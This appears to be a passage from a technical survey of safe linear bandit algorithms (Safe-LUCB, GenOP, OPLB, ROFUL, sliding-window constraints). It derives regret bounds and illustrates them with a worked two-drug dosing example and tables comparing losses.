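Reg_T ≤ Σ r_t²/Δ ≤ (4β_T²/Δ) Σ q_t ≤ (8dβ_T²/Δ) log(1 + TL²/(λd)).

The argument does not need Cauchy–Schwarz, so the bound has no √T factor. Since β_T² is of order d log T, the bound is of order d² log²T/Δ. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (Baumgärtner, Simpson and Diehl, 2026) gives this argument for finite action sets and extends it to polytopes.

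With the same constants as before and Δ = 0.5, the bounds compare as follows.

| Patients | Trivial bound | General bound | Gap bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 15,400 | 47,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 225,000 | 101,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 2,940,000 | 173,000 |

The gap bound is useless for ten thousand patients but tighter than the general bound for a million. It is tighter exactly when Δ exceeds the average loss per round that the general bound allows, so with a small gap this can take a very large number of rounds. The learner does not need to know Δ, because both bounds apply to the same rule and only the analysis differs.

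This fast rate does not conflict with the lower bound, because it applies to a fixed problem as T grows, while the lower bound uses a harder problem for each T. The lower bound's construction uses the cube, which is also a polytope, but the gap there is 2/√T. Dividing by a gap this small makes the logarithmic bound larger than the general one.

The argument also needs a fixed list of corners, which a certified set that changes from round to round does not offer.

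### How the bound became tighter

Almost all the progress since 2008 has come from step 1. Dani and colleagues proved a regret bound of order d log T·√(T log(T/δ)) that holds only for sufficiently large T, and a gap bound of order (d²/Δ) log²T·log(T/δ). Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used the same kind of algorithm with a smaller confidence set. Their general bound is of order d log T·√T + √(dT log(T/δ)) and holds from the first round. For a gap Δ they obtained (log(1/δ)/Δ)(log T + d log log T)², which removes one logarithm of T and the factor d² from the leading term.

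Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis came between the two. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues extract from their paper a bound on the accumulated noise, which for t ≥ 2 is

2κ²R √(log t) √(d log t + log(1/δ)), with κ² = 3 + 2 log((L² + λd)/λ).

In the example with five drugs and ten thousand patients, the older bound is about 280. The 2011 bound is 6.6, using the same ceiling on the determinant as in step 4. Both grow only logarithmically with t, but an algorithm using the older bound would have a bonus about forty times larger and would explore for far longer. The practical benefit can therefore be greater than the change in the rate suggests. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues report a logarithmic improvement in their bounds but a "vast improvement" in their experiments.

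Baumgärtner and colleagues tighten the radius once more. The older proof computes a bound A on the bias from the ridge penalty and a bound B on the accumulated noise, then adds them to get a radius of A + B. Baumgärtner and colleagues instead use a 2026 result by Simpson and colleagues that bounds the combined error directly, which gives a radius of √(A² + B²). In the running example, A = 1 and B = 6.63, so the radius falls from 7.63 to 6.71 and the regret bound from about 13,300 to 11,700. (The earlier figure of 15,400 is higher than both because the formula for β_t used so far is a slightly looser version of the older radius.) The radius shrinks by at most a factor of √2, when A and B are equal, and the regret bound still grows at the same rate.

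Their paper covers a wider setting than the linear bandit. In *gray-box optimisation*, the learner observes several outputs and knows the function that turns them into a cost, much like the function f of Hutchinson and colleagues. The five steps still hold almost unchanged as long as the cost cannot change abruptly. The width in step 3 is then multiplied by a factor that depends on how sensitive the cost is to the outputs.

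Baumgärtner and colleagues make a second change, to the algorithm. If the physician knows that some parameter values are impossible, such as a negative concentration, they exclude those values from the optimistic search, so the learner never picks an action for a benefit that could not exist. They tested this in a two-dimensional linear bandit with 300 random draws of the true parameter, and the average regret fell from 1.9 to 1.2.

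Another of their simulations shows which actions the optimistic rule explores. A steelworks mixes scrap from five heaps with unknown copper content and earns less when the copper exceeds a target. Over 15 rounds, the optimistic rule had a regret of 0.90, compared with 1.55 for acting on the current estimates alone and 1.18 for adding an explicit reward for reducing uncertainty. The optimistic rule never bought from the most expensive heap, so it never measured that heap's copper content. This did not add to its regret, because no plausible copper content would have made the heap worth buying. One run of 15 rounds is weak evidence for the size of the advantage, but the behaviour is consistent with step 3.

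Their theory assumes that a solver finds the best optimistic pair in every round, which they call a major challenge in practice. They leave constraints on the unknown outputs, and therefore safe exploration, to future work.

### When past actions decide what is safe now

Knowing the safe set is not always enough for step 2. For example, a physician may treat one patient every day with drugs that build up in the body, so that the total toxicity over any seven consecutive days must stay below a limit. The physician knows the limit and the toxicities, but today's permissible dose depends on the doses given over the previous six days. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili, 2026) studies this type of problem, in which every block of w consecutive actions must belong to a known set and the learner is compared with the best permitted sequence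 of actions.

The first result about learning is negative. Let actions be numbers between −1 and 1, let θ be either 1 or −1, and require any two consecutive actions to be equal. The learner's first action x_1 then fixes all the others. Its regret is T(1 − x_1) if θ = 1 and T(1 + x_1) if θ = −1. These add up to 2T, so the regret is at least T for one of the two values of θ. The learner knows from the start that the best action is safe. Even if noise-free readings let it identify that action after one round, it could no longer switch to it.

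The main concern is therefore how quickly the learner can change course. Hosseini and colleagues first consider convex limits under which a permitted block stays permitted when its first action is moved to the end. A budget on total toxicity is one example. Under such limits, repeating one well-chosen action is optimal when w divides T, because replacing each action in a permitted block with the block's average leaves the total linear reward unchanged and keeps the block permitted. When w does not divide T, a varying schedule can do better by an amount that grows at most in proportion to w, for instance by giving the high doses first in a final week that is cut short.

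The *transition diameter* τ is the largest number of rounds the learner needs to get from repeating one permitted action to repeating another. With a budget, τ is w − 1, since the learner can start giving the new dose and wait until it has replaced the whole remembered history. Like the variant of OFUL that needs less computation, the algorithm computes a new optimistic action only when the determinant of the Gram matrix has doubled. It then moves to that action through permitted intermediate ones.

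The algorithm makes few transitions because it updates only when the determinant doubles. With d = 5, T = 10,000 and λ = L = 1, this happens at most 54 times. For a seven-day budget, each change takes at most six days, so transitions take at most 324 of the 10,000 days. In general, the regret is of order d√T + τd + w, up to logarithmic factors. Hosseini and colleagues prove that some loss proportional to τ is unavoidable, but leave open whether the factor of d multiplying τ is also necessary.

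Without the rotation property, the best schedule may have to vary over time, and the learner has to plan over the remaining rounds. The regret is then of order d√T + dD + w, again up to logarithmic factors, where D is the largest number of rounds needed to get from any workable history to any other. The added regret is modest, but the computing time for exact planning grows like the number of actions to the power w. With ten possible doses and a window of seven, there are already ten million combinations to check in each round.

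Hosseini and colleagues also tested the approach on video recommendations, using data from 100 users of the Kuaishou platform, with a limit on how often any category could appear within a recent window. Over 5,000 rounds, their planner recomputed its policy 57 times on average and never broke the limit. Its regret per round was 0.031, compared with 0.028 for a learner that kept to the limit but recomputed its choice in every round. An optimistic learner that ignored the limit had a regret per round of 0.018, but it broke the limit about 4,200 times.

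## Exploring first, then optimising inside the certified set

While the learner is still finding out where the limit lies, the best safe action x* may be outside the certified set. The optimistic rule can then settle permanently on a worse action.

### How the plain rule gets stuck

In the two-drug example, the physician gives one drug at a time. The estimates are θ̂ = (0.6, 0.5) and â = (0.5, 0.5), the toxicity limit is 0.5, β is 1 and V = diag(100, 4). Suppose the true values are θ = (0.6, 0.75) and a = (0.5, 0.2). Both vectors lie inside their ellipsoids, as the confidence guarantee requires, but a few unlucky readings have made drug two look less helpful and more toxic than it is. The best safe action is a full dose of drug two, which gives a reward of 0.75 at a toxicity of 0.2. A full dose of drug one gives a reward of 0.6 and just meets the limit.

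At its largest certified dose, drug two still has an optimistic benefit of exactly 0.5 whatever its width, so no choice of β can make it look better. For drug one, let w₁ be the width of a full dose and hold the estimates at their true values. Until the learner can certify a full dose, the optimistic benefit is

0.5 × (0.6 + w₁)/(0.5 + w₁),

which is above 0.5 for every w₁. The learner therefore gives drug one to every patient. Readings from drug one say nothing about drug two, so the estimates for drug two never change and the learner never tries it again. As w₁ shrinks, the dose of drug one rises from 0.833 towards 1 and the loss per patient falls from 0.25 towards 0.15. It never gets below 0.15. Ten thousand patients lose at least 1,500 in total, and the regret grows in proportion to T.

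In reality the estimates for drug one would vary a little. But the learner switches only if drug one's estimated benefit falls to its estimated toxicity or below. The true benefit is 0.1 higher than the true toxicity, so moderate noise is unlikely to make the learner switch.

The trap depends on the safety test. If the test could also use the bound ‖a‖ ≤ 1, the learner could always give 0.5 of drug two, however wide the ellipsoid. The optimistic benefit of that dose grows with β and would exceed drug one's once β passed 1.4.

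Moradipari and colleagues tested the plain rule, which they called Naive Safe-LUCB, on 30 random problems with four-dimensional actions. It generally had poor regret, and they attributed this to a lack of the exploration needed to expand the certified set.

### Random doses before optimistic ones

Amani and colleagues' repair in Safe-LUCB is an initial exploration phase. For the first T′ rounds, the learner ignores reward and draws actions at random from a set it knows to be safe, such as all actions of length at most b/S_a. From round T′ + 1 on, it chooses the optimistic pair within the certified set, as before. Gangrade and colleagues call this a "safely-explore-and-commit strategy", although after exploring the learner keeps updating its estimates every round rather than committing to one action.

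The random phase has to cover every direction. Let ρ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xxᵀ under the random draw. If the actions are uniform on a sphere of radius r, then ρ = r²/d. In the two-drug example with S_a = 1, the physician can toss a coin to decide which drug to give at a dose of 0.5, so ρ = 0.25/2 = 0.125.

After T′ rounds the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix should be about λ + ρT′. A standard inequality for sums of independent random matrices, the matrix Chernoff bound, makes this precise:

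λ_min(V_{T′+1}) ≥ λ + ρT′/2 with probability at least 1 − δ, if T′ ≥ (8L²/ρ) log(d/δ).

The inequality requires independent draws, but the actions that the optimistic rule chooses depend on earlier readings. The proof therefore relies on a separate exploration phase. The bound still holds in every later round because the Gram matrix never shrinks.

### The regret of safety

The loss in a later round splits into two parts:

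θᵀ(x* − x_t) = [θ̃_tᵀx_t − θᵀx_t] + [θᵀx* − θ̃_tᵀx_t].

The left bracket is the estimation error, the amount by which the learner overestimates the action it plays. It is at most 2w_t(x_t), and the argument for known safe sets bounds its sum by order d√T log T. Amani and colleagues call the right bracket the *regret of safety*, which is zero or negative whenever x* is in the certified set.

At the start of the two-drug example, the learner expects 0.583 from drug one and gets 0.5, while x* would give 0.75. The estimation error is 0.083 and the regret of safety is 0.167. More readings of drug one reduce the estimation error to zero, but the regret of safety only falls to 0.15.

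To bound the regret of safety, look for a scaled-down version of x* that the learner can certify. As long as the ellipsoid contains a, the estimated toxicity of any action is at most one width above the truth, and the safety test adds another width. The action αx* therefore passes if

α(aᵀx* + 2w_t(x*)) ≤ b.

Since aᵀx* ≤ b, the choice α = b/(b + 2w_t(x*)) always works. The pair (αx*, θ) was then among the candidates, so the optimistic pair promises at least αθᵀx*. If expected rewards are at most 1, this gives

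regret of safety ≤ 1 − α ≤ 2w_t(x*)/b.

The width here belongs to x*, which the learner may never have played. The elliptical potential lemma only limits the widths of actions that the learner does play, so it is no help. What does help is the smallest eigenvalue. No action of length at most L can have a width above β_tL/√λ_min(V_t), and after the random phase

w_t(x*) ≤ √2·β_T L/√(2λ + ρT′).

The learner has not had to guess where x* lies. It has measured every direction well enough to cover x* wherever it is.

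### When the best action leaves some slack

Write Δ_s for the safety gap b − aᵀx*, the slack that the limit leaves at the best safe action. The full action x* passes the safety test once 2w_t(x*) ≤ Δ_s. Putting in the bound on the width and solving for T′ shows that this happens after

T′ = 8L²β_T²/(ρΔ_s²) − 2λ/ρ

random rounds, provided that T′ also meets the minimum for the eigenvalue bound. Because β_T² grows like log T, so does T′. From then on the regret of safety is at most zero, and the learner does as well as one that knew the safe set. If no action can lose more than 2 per round, the total regret is at most 2T′ plus the usual term of order √T log T.

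In the example, Δ_s is 0.3. With β held at 1, the formula gives an exploration phase of about 700 patients. The learner loses an average of 0.41 per patient during this phase, or roughly 290 in total. If the estimates are close to the truth by then, the learner moves straight to a full dose of drug two and loses nothing more. The plain rule has lost at least 300 by the 2,000th patient, and its total loss continues to grow.

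The formula is sensitive to its inputs. A gap of 0.03 instead of 0.3 would require about 71,000 patients. If the physician's bound S_a on the toxicity vector is ten times too large, the random doses shrink by a factor of 10, ρ shrinks by a factor of 100, and the random phase becomes 100 times longer.

Amani and colleagues also show that T′ need not grow with T if the learner intersects all its past ellipsoids instead of using only the latest one. The certified set then never shrinks, so x* stays in it once it enters. The total regret keeps the same order because the √T term dominates.

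One of their simulations compares the rule with and without the random phase over 100,000 rounds. The actions are points in a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. In the notation used here, the reward weights are (−0.9, −0.044), the risk weights are about (0.62, 1.64), and the limit is 0.9. The best safe action is the corner (−1, −1). With 1,054 random rounds, the certified set contains this corner when the optimistic phase begins. Without them, the set still does not contain it after 50,000 rounds, and the regret is far worse. The risk at the corner is about −2.26, so the plain rule can fail even when the best action's risk is far below the limit. The simulation covers only one problem, in which the learner gets no readings of the risk, so it does not measure how often the plain rule fails.

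### When there is no slack, or nobody knows how much

When X is convex, a positive safety gap is a strong assumption, because it requires x* to be the best action even without a safety limit. If the gap were positive and any action in X gave more reward than x*, the learner could mix a little of that action into x* and earn more while staying within the limit, so x* would not be the best safe action. In the example, the gap is positive because a full dose of drug two is the best single-drug treatment even without the limit. If the physician could combine the drugs, with each dose between 0 and 1, the best safe combination would be 0.6 of drug one with a full dose of drug two. Its toxicity is exactly at the limit of 0.5, so the gap is zero.

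With a zero gap, no fixed amount of exploration will reliably certify x* itself. The learner has to make do with αx*, and the regret of safety in each later round is at most

2√2·β_T L/(b√(2λ + ρT′)).

Over T rounds this adds up to something of order T/√T′, while the random phase costs something of order T′. A longer random phase raises one cost and lowers the other. They are equal when T′ = T/√T′, so T′ is of order T^(2/3), and so is the regret, up to logarithmic factors. With the constants, Amani and colleagues choose

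T₀ = (β_T L·T/(b√(2ρ)))^(2/3).

In the example, again with β at 1, T₀ is 1,170 for ten thousand patients and about 25,200 for a million. A physician who knew that the gap was 0.3 could stop exploring after 700 patients in both cases. The average loss still goes to zero, but it falls by a factor of only 4.6 when the number of patients grows a hundredfold. If the total loss grew as √T, the average would fall by a factor of 10.

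A zero gap is even worse for a fixed list of actions, because the scaled-down action αx* is usually not on the list and the learner cannot fall back on it. Amani and colleagues therefore assume a positive gap in every round when they extend Safe-LUCB to lists that change from round to round.

In the variant GSLUCB, a learner that does not know the gap Δ_s computes a lower confidence bound on it in every random round. It puts this bound into the formula for T′ and stops exploring after that many rounds, or after T₀ rounds at the latest. One way to get the bound is to find the best safe action under each plausible parameter and take the smallest slack among these actions. This is hard to compute in general. Amani and colleagues implemented it only for finite lists, and they do not prove a separate regret bound for GSLUCB.

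GSLUCB did much better than Safe-LUCB with the gap assumed to be zero, and came close to Safe-LUCB with the true gap, on 20 random problems that each had 15 actions in four dimensions and a positive gap. This is encouraging for short lists of actions, but it is little evidence about convex sets of doses, where the gap is zero whenever the safety limit rules out the dose that would otherwise be best.

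### When the learner cannot measure the risk

A second difficulty in the model behind Safe-LUCB is that the learner never observes a toxicity reading. Playing x reveals the loss μᵀx plus noise, but the safety of x depends on μᵀBx, which is the loss at a different point, Bx.

Suppose that B makes the toxicity of each drug equal to the benefit of the other. The physician then learns how toxic drug two is by giving drug one, and can learn the toxicity of drug one only by giving drug two. A learner that settles on drug one will never find out whether it could safely raise the dose. The safety test uses the width β_t‖Bx‖ instead of β_t‖x‖, with both norms weighted by the inverse Gram matrix, and repeating x need not reduce this width much.

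A similar difficulty arises in *partial monitoring*, the study of repeated choice problems in which the feedback may not reveal the reward. According to *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023), neither optimism nor posterior sampling is enough for sublinear regret in all such problems. That result is about rewards, but the same reasoning applies to safety, because optimism leads the learner to actions that look good, and these may not give it the information it needs.

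Amani and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can beat T^(2/3) in their model when the gap is zero. *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2020) uses another algorithm to match their √T rate for a positive gap, but does not discuss the zero-gap case. Moradipari and colleagues point out that √T is possible in special cases. For example, if B is the identity, safety depends on μᵀx, so every loss reading is also a safety reading.

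For general B, there is good reason to think that T^(2/3) is necessary. Let the toxicities be the swapped benefits, as above. Let the limit be 0.6 and let each coordinate, a departure from a standard dose, range from −1 to 1. Compare two possible worlds:

| | Benefits | Toxicities | Benefit of (0.5, 1) | Toxicity of (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | (0.2, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
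| World B | (0.2 + ε, 0.8 − ε/2) | (0.8 − ε/2, 0.2 + ε) | 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.75ε |

The action (0.5, 1) is the best safe action in world A and unsafe in world B, but its expected benefit is the same in both, so playing it does not help the learner tell the two worlds apart. If the learner plays another action, the expected readings in the two worlds differ by at most a constant multiple of ε. With noise of size 1, it needs about 1/ε² such rounds, each of which adds a constant amount of regret. Playing closer to (0.5, 1) does not reduce the total regret, because halving the distance halves the regret per round but quarters the information.

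A learner that does not find out which world it is in must choose actions that are safe in both. In world A, this adds about 0.19ε of regret per round. The total regret is therefore at least of the order of the smaller of 1/ε² and εT. Both equal T^(2/3) when ε = T^(−1/3).

This is a sketch, and a full proof would have to specify what the learner needs to tell the worlds apart. It also covers only the model without toxicity readings. When the learner can measure toxicity, playing (0.5, 1) directly reveals whether that action is over the limit, and later algorithms reach √T regret without a separate exploration phase. Safe-LUCB's T^(2/3) regret thus comes partly from missing feedback and partly from exploring blindly, and only the first part seems unavoidable.

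The random phase is still used. In *The Safety-Privacy Tradeoff in Linear Bandits* (2025), a central coordinator draws random safe actions for many users before switching to the optimistic rule. The proof uses a shrunken safe set to bound the regret caused by the safety constraint, much as above.

### Safe sets with sharp corners

Scaling x* down works because the limit is a single linear inequality and the zero action is safe. If the responses Θx must lie in an arbitrary known set E, the straight path from the best response to zero may leave E. Hutchinson and colleagues therefore use the shape of E to measure how much reward is lost by being cautious.

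Let D be a closed and bounded set with some interior. Shrinking D by h keeps only the points whose surrounding ball of radius h lies entirely in D. The *sharpness* of D at h is the greatest distance from any point of D to the nearest remaining point. The ball represents the learner's uncertainty about a response, so sharpness measures how far a cautious learner may have to stay from the best response.

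For a disc, the sharpness is h. In a corner of angle φ in a flat shape, a ball of radius h is closest to the tip when it touches both sides, and its centre is then h/sin(φ/2) from the tip. This distance is 1.4h for a right angle, 3.9h for 30 degrees and 11.5h for 10 degrees. For a polytope in m dimensions, Hutchinson and colleagues prove that sharpness is at most √m·K·h with Euclidean balls. K is the largest condition number of any m linearly independent constraints, and it is large when some of them are nearly parallel. For a right angle in the plane, K is 1 and the bound is exact.

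The bound extends to every *polytope-sharp* set, meaning a set in which each point belongs to some polytope that has an interior and fits inside the set. All convex sets with an interior qualify, and so do some non-convex ones, such as an L-shape. A disc with a thin line sticking out does not qualify, because no ball around a point on the line fits inside the set, so the learner could never certify a response there.

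The algorithm is again a random phase followed by the joint choice, with the reward f(Θx) in place of θᵀx. After the random phase, every plausible response to an action lies within

ℓ = 2√2·β_T L/√(2λ + ρT′)

of the true response in each coordinate. Shrink the set of achievable safe responses by ℓ, using a box instead of a ball. Each response that survives comes from a certified action, so the optimistic pair promises at least as much as the surviving response nearest to the best one. If f changes by at most M per unit of distance, the regret of safety in a round is at most M times the sharpness at ℓ.

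For polytope-sharp sets, the sharpness is at most a constant times ℓ, and ℓ shrinks like 1/√T′. The balance is therefore the same as before, and choosing T′ of order T^(2/3) gives regret of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. The sharpness must be measured on the set of achievable safe responses, because the available actions can give this set a sharp corner even when the safety set is smooth. The learner must also know roughly how far this set can shrink before it becomes empty, because the theorem requires a random phase long enough to keep the shrunken set nonempty.

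The general theorem also covers some sets outside this class, such as a spike bounded by the curves y = x² and y = −x², whose sides meet at an angle of zero. A ball of radius h fits only at a distance of about √h from the tip. The regret from caution is therefore of order T/T′^(1/4), and balancing it against T′ gives total regret of order T^(4/5), which still grows more slowly than T.

Hutchinson and colleagues tested the effect of sharpness on three double pyramids in three dimensions. The pyramids had half-lengths of 10, 20 and 30 along the first axis, and 10 along the other two. The reward was the first coordinate of the response, so the best response was at the tip on the first axis. To keep a box of half-width h inside the pyramid, the learner has to move the box's centre back from that tip by 3h, 5h and 7h respectively.

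Each set had six trials of 1,000 rounds, the first 100 of them random. After the random phase, regret grew more slowly than time and depended on the sharpness of the set. The three sets were meant to allow the same maximum shrinkage, each containing a Euclidean ball of radius 10, but the largest balls that fit inside them have radii of only about 5.8, 6.7 and 6.9. The sharper sets have slightly more room in the middle, so a lack of space there cannot explain a higher regret. Six trials of one problem support a link between corners and regret, but they are too few and too short to confirm the rate T^(2/3), especially as the plotted regret leaves out the random phase.

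## Removing the exploration phase: larger bonuses and optimistic directions

Safe-LUCB starts with random doses because its regret bound contains the width of the best safe action x*, and the learner may never play x*. If every patient also provides a toxicity reading, the random phase is unnecessary. The learner then needs a rule that keeps each round's loss to at most a constant times the width of the action it *plays*. By the elliptical potential lemma, the total regret is then of order d√T log T.

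Two rules remove the exploration phase while still playing only certified actions. One increases the bonus for uncertainty. The other picks a direction, meaning a drug or a fixed mixture of drugs, using optimistic estimates of both benefit and toxicity, then lowers the dose until it is certified.

### A larger bonus

The first repair changes one number in the plain rule. The learner chooses the certified action that maximises

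θ̂_tᵀx + κw_t(x), for a fixed κ ≥ 1.

The safety test keeps the original width, so κ has no effect on safety. Hutchinson and colleagues call this rule GenOP, for "generic optimism-pessimism", because several earlier algorithms are variants of it. Moradipari and colleagues enlarge the random draw in posterior sampling for the same reason that GenOP enlarges the bonus.

To see how large κ must be, assume that no action is longer than 1, so that θᵀx* is at most S_θ, the known bound on the length of θ. As before, the scaled-down action αx* with α = b/(b + 2w_t(x*)) is certified. It is also in X, because X contains every scaled-down version of its actions. (Such a set is *star-convex* around zero, a weaker property than convexity.) The learner could have chosen αx*, so the action it did choose scores at least as high:

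θ̂_tᵀx_t + κw_t(x_t) ≥ α(θ̂_tᵀx* + κw_t(x*)) ≥ α(θᵀx* + (κ − 1)w_t(x*)).

The second inequality holds because the estimated benefit of x* is at most one width below the truth. The right-hand side reaches θᵀx* when

θᵀx* + (κ − 1)w_t(x*) ≥ θᵀx*·(1 + 2w_t(x*)/b).

Subtracting θᵀx* from both sides and dividing by the width leaves κ − 1 ≥ 2θᵀx*/b. The learner does not know θᵀx*, but it can replace it with the upper bound S_θ, which gives

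κ = 1 + 2S_θ/b.

The width of x* cancels. Uncertainty about x* lowers its certified dose but also raises its bonus, and with this κ the larger bonus always makes up for the lower dose. One fixed κ therefore works in every round, wherever x* lies.

The rest of the proof is the same as for a known safe set. The score of x_t is at least θᵀx* and exceeds the true reward of x_t by at most (1 + κ)w_t(x_t), so this is also the most the learner can lose in the round. Over T rounds, with λ ≥ 1,

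Reg_T ≤ (1 + κ)β_T√(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

With a known safe set, the factor in front is 2 instead of 1 + κ.

In the two-drug example, where the plain rule never leaves drug one, the largest certified doses of drugs one and two now score

0.833 × (0.6 + 0.1κ) = 0.5 + 0.083κ and 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5κ) = 0.25 + 0.25κ.

The learner switches to drug two once κ exceeds 1.5, a threshold that depends on the current estimates. With b = 0.5 and S_θ = 1, the formula gives κ = 5, which is well above this threshold because the formula covers every θ and a within the assumed bounds.

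The larger bonus works because it breaks the cancellation that trapped the plain rule. Let p be the estimated benefit of a full dose, q its estimated toxicity and w its width. If the safety test is what limits the dose, the score is

b(p + κw)/(q + w),

which rises with w exactly when κq > p. For drug two, p and q are equal, so with κ = 1 the width makes no difference. With any larger κ, uncertainty is an advantage again.

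The switch lowers the next patient's true benefit from 0.5, with the certified dose of drug one, to 0.375, with half a dose of drug two. It also lets the learner find out how much of drug two is safe.

### Mixing actions at random

Pacchiano and colleagues introduced the larger bonus in OPLB, the "optimistic-pessimistic linear bandit" algorithm. OPLB uses their milder constraint, which limits the average risk of the distribution from which the learner draws its action. The algorithm starts from a safe action x_0 whose risk c_0 the learner knows.

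In each round OPLB certifies the distributions whose average risk is at most b under every plausible a. It then chooses the certified distribution and the plausible θ that together promise the highest average reward. The confidence set for θ has radius α_rβ_t and the one for a has radius α_cβ_t, with

α_c = 1 and α_r = 1 + 2/(b − c_0).

This is the formula for κ with 1 in place of S_θ, because Pacchiano and colleagues assume that expected rewards are at most 1, and with the margin b − c_0 at the safe action in place of b. Their regret bound is of order d√T/(b − c_0), up to logarithmic factors. Drawing the action at random adds a smaller term to the bound, because the learner observes only the action it draws, while the rule evaluates the average of the distribution.

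The learner also uses the exact value of c_0. It splits every action into a part along x_0 and a part orthogonal to it, and estimates risk only for the orthogonal part. The risk of x_0 then has no uncertainty, so x_0 is certified safe from the first round.

Randomisation also helps when the actions come from a fixed list that does not contain αx*, because the learner can play x* with probability α and x_0 otherwise. However, the limit then applies only on average. Suppose a treatment has toxicity 0.8, the limit is 0.5, and the alternative is no treatment. Treating 62.5 per cent of patients satisfies the constraint, but every treated patient is exposed to toxicity well above the limit.

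That would be unacceptable in a clinic, but it may be fine for a company that sends notifications to its app's users and wants to limit how many opt out. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) mention this application in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, their extended version of the work.

OPLB is hard to compute in general. Computation is easier with K unrelated treatments, where a reading on one gives no information about the others. With m risk limits, some best distribution uses at most m + 1 treatments, so a single toxicity limit never requires mixing more than two. The learner can find its distribution with a linear program, and the regret is of order √(KT)/(b − c_0). Treating this as a linear bandit in K dimensions would give K√T instead of √(KT).

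The 2024 paper also returns to the stricter limit, where every action must be safe with high probability. Its algorithm for this case, LC-LUCB, needs an action set that is star-convex around x_0: for every action in the set, the whole line from x_0 to that action must belong to it too. The regret is of order

(1 + (1 − r_0)/(b − c_0))·d√T,

up to logarithmic factors, where r_0 is the expected reward of x_0. A cautious learner stays closer to x_0 than it would like, and this costs less if x_0 is itself a good treatment.

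A good standard treatment may be no better a starting point than no treatment, because its toxicity leaves less room to experiment. Suppose the toxicity limit is b = 0.5, and the standard treatment has benefit r_0 = 0.6 and toxicity c_0 = 0.3. The ratio (1 − r_0)/(b − c_0) is then 0.4/0.2 = 2, the same as for the zero dose, where it is 1/0.5.

LC-LUCB also allows the set of actions to change from patient to patient. Pacchiano and colleagues acknowledge that, except in special cases, it does not remove the T^(2/3) rate in Amani and colleagues' model, which has no toxicity readings.

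### Choosing the direction first

The second repair, by Hutchinson and colleagues, leaves the bonus unchanged. It starts from the observation that the best safe action goes as far in its direction as safety allows. If the physician could safely increase every dose in x* by one per cent, the benefit (assuming it is positive) would also rise by one per cent, so x* would not be the best safe action. The learner therefore has to find the best direction and how far it can safely go in it.

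Their algorithm, ROFUL ("restrained optimism in the face of uncertainty for linear bandits"), separates the two decisions:

1. Find the action x̃_t that maximises θ̂_tᵀx + w_t(x) over the *plausibly* safe set.
2. Find the largest scale γ_t between 0 and 1 at which γ_tx̃_t is certified or has length at most b/S_a.
3. Play x_t = γ_tx̃_t.

The first step is optimistic about toxicity as well as benefit. This optimism cannot harm a patient because the step only selects the direction. The second step sets how much the patient receives, and it is as cautious as Safe-LUCB.

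In the two-drug example, full doses of both drugs are plausibly safe. The optimistic benefit is 0.7 for drug one and 1.0 for drug two, so x̃_t is a full dose of drug two. The largest certified dose is half of that, so the learner plays 0.5·e₂. Unlike the plain rule, ROFUL compares the drugs before it lowers the dose.

### Why one round of ROFUL costs little

The loss in a round has two parts:

θᵀ(x* − x_t) = θᵀ(x* − x̃_t) + θᵀ(x̃_t − x_t).

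The learner incurs one loss from choosing the wrong optimistic action and another from lowering the dose. Both depend on how far the learner has to scale down.

Because x̃_t is plausibly safe, â_tᵀx̃_t − w_t(x̃_t) ≤ b. The certified set requires a plus sign in front of the width, and changing the sign adds 2w_t(x̃_t) to the left-hand side. Scaling by b/(b + 2w_t(x̃_t)) therefore always produces a certified action, so γ_t is at least this large. Multiplying out gives

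γ_tb + 2γ_tw_t(x̃_t) ≥ b.

Scaling an action scales its width by the same factor, so γ_tw_t(x̃_t) is just w_t(x_t), and hence

1 − γ_t ≤ 2w_t(x_t)/b.

When b is at most S_a, the length rule gives a second bound: γ_t ≥ b/S_a, since no action is longer than 1.

For the loss from lowering the dose, write it as (1 − γ_t)θᵀx̃_t. This is at most 2‖θ‖w_t(x_t)/b.

The loss from the wrong optimistic action is also small, because x* is always plausibly safe and so was among the candidates for x̃_t. The optimistic benefit of x̃_t is therefore at least θᵀx*, which means that the true benefit of x̃_t falls short of θᵀx* by at most 2w_t(x̃_t). This width equals w_t(x_t)/γ_t, so the shortfall is at most 2S_aw_t(x_t)/b. Together,

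θᵀ(x* − x_t) ≤ 2w_t(x_t)·(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b.

The width of x* does not appear here either. The learner may be wrong about the direction, but it then plays a scaled version of that same direction and gets the readings that correct the error. Summing over rounds gives the theorem of Hutchinson and colleagues: with λ ≥ 1 and probability at least 1 − δ, ROFUL satisfies the limit in every round and

Reg_T ≤ 2((‖θ‖ + S_a)/b)·β_T√(2dT log(1 + T/(λd))).

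### Comparing the two repairs

The two regret bounds differ only in the factor in front, which is 2 + 2S_θ/b for GenOP and 2(‖θ‖ + S_a)/b for ROFUL. ROFUL has the smaller factor exactly when

S_θ − ‖θ‖ > S_a − b.

The left side is how much the learner overestimates the length of θ, and the right side is how much the bound on a exceeds the limit. In the two-drug example with S_a = 1, the two sides are 0.04 and 0.5, so GenOP has the better bound, with a factor of 6 compared with 7.8 for ROFUL. If the physician knew only that θ has length at most 2, GenOP's factor would rise to 10 and ROFUL's would stay the same.

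The bounds poorly predict what happens in the example. If β stays at 1 and all further readings are free of noise, ROFUL gives drug two to every patient from then on, raises the dose from 0.5 to 1 over 26 patients, and loses nothing after that.

GenOP with κ = 5 raises the dose of drug two in the same way. After about 900 patients, however, it starts giving some patients drug one again, because the fivefold bonus still makes that drug look better than it is. These returns to drug one account for about 250 of the first 10,000 patients. The total losses over 10,000 patients are as follows.

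| Rule | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Plain rule | more than 1,500 |
| 700 random rounds, then the plain rule | about 290 |
| GenOP with κ = 5 | about 60 |
| ROFUL | about 5 |

The example shows a weakness of a fixed κ, which must be large enough for the worst case from the start and stays that large even when the data are favourable. ROFUL instead uses a scale γ_t that depends on the current width and moves towards the largest safe dose as the readings come in. Because the example has no noise and was built to make the plain rule fail, it does not show which repair is better in general.

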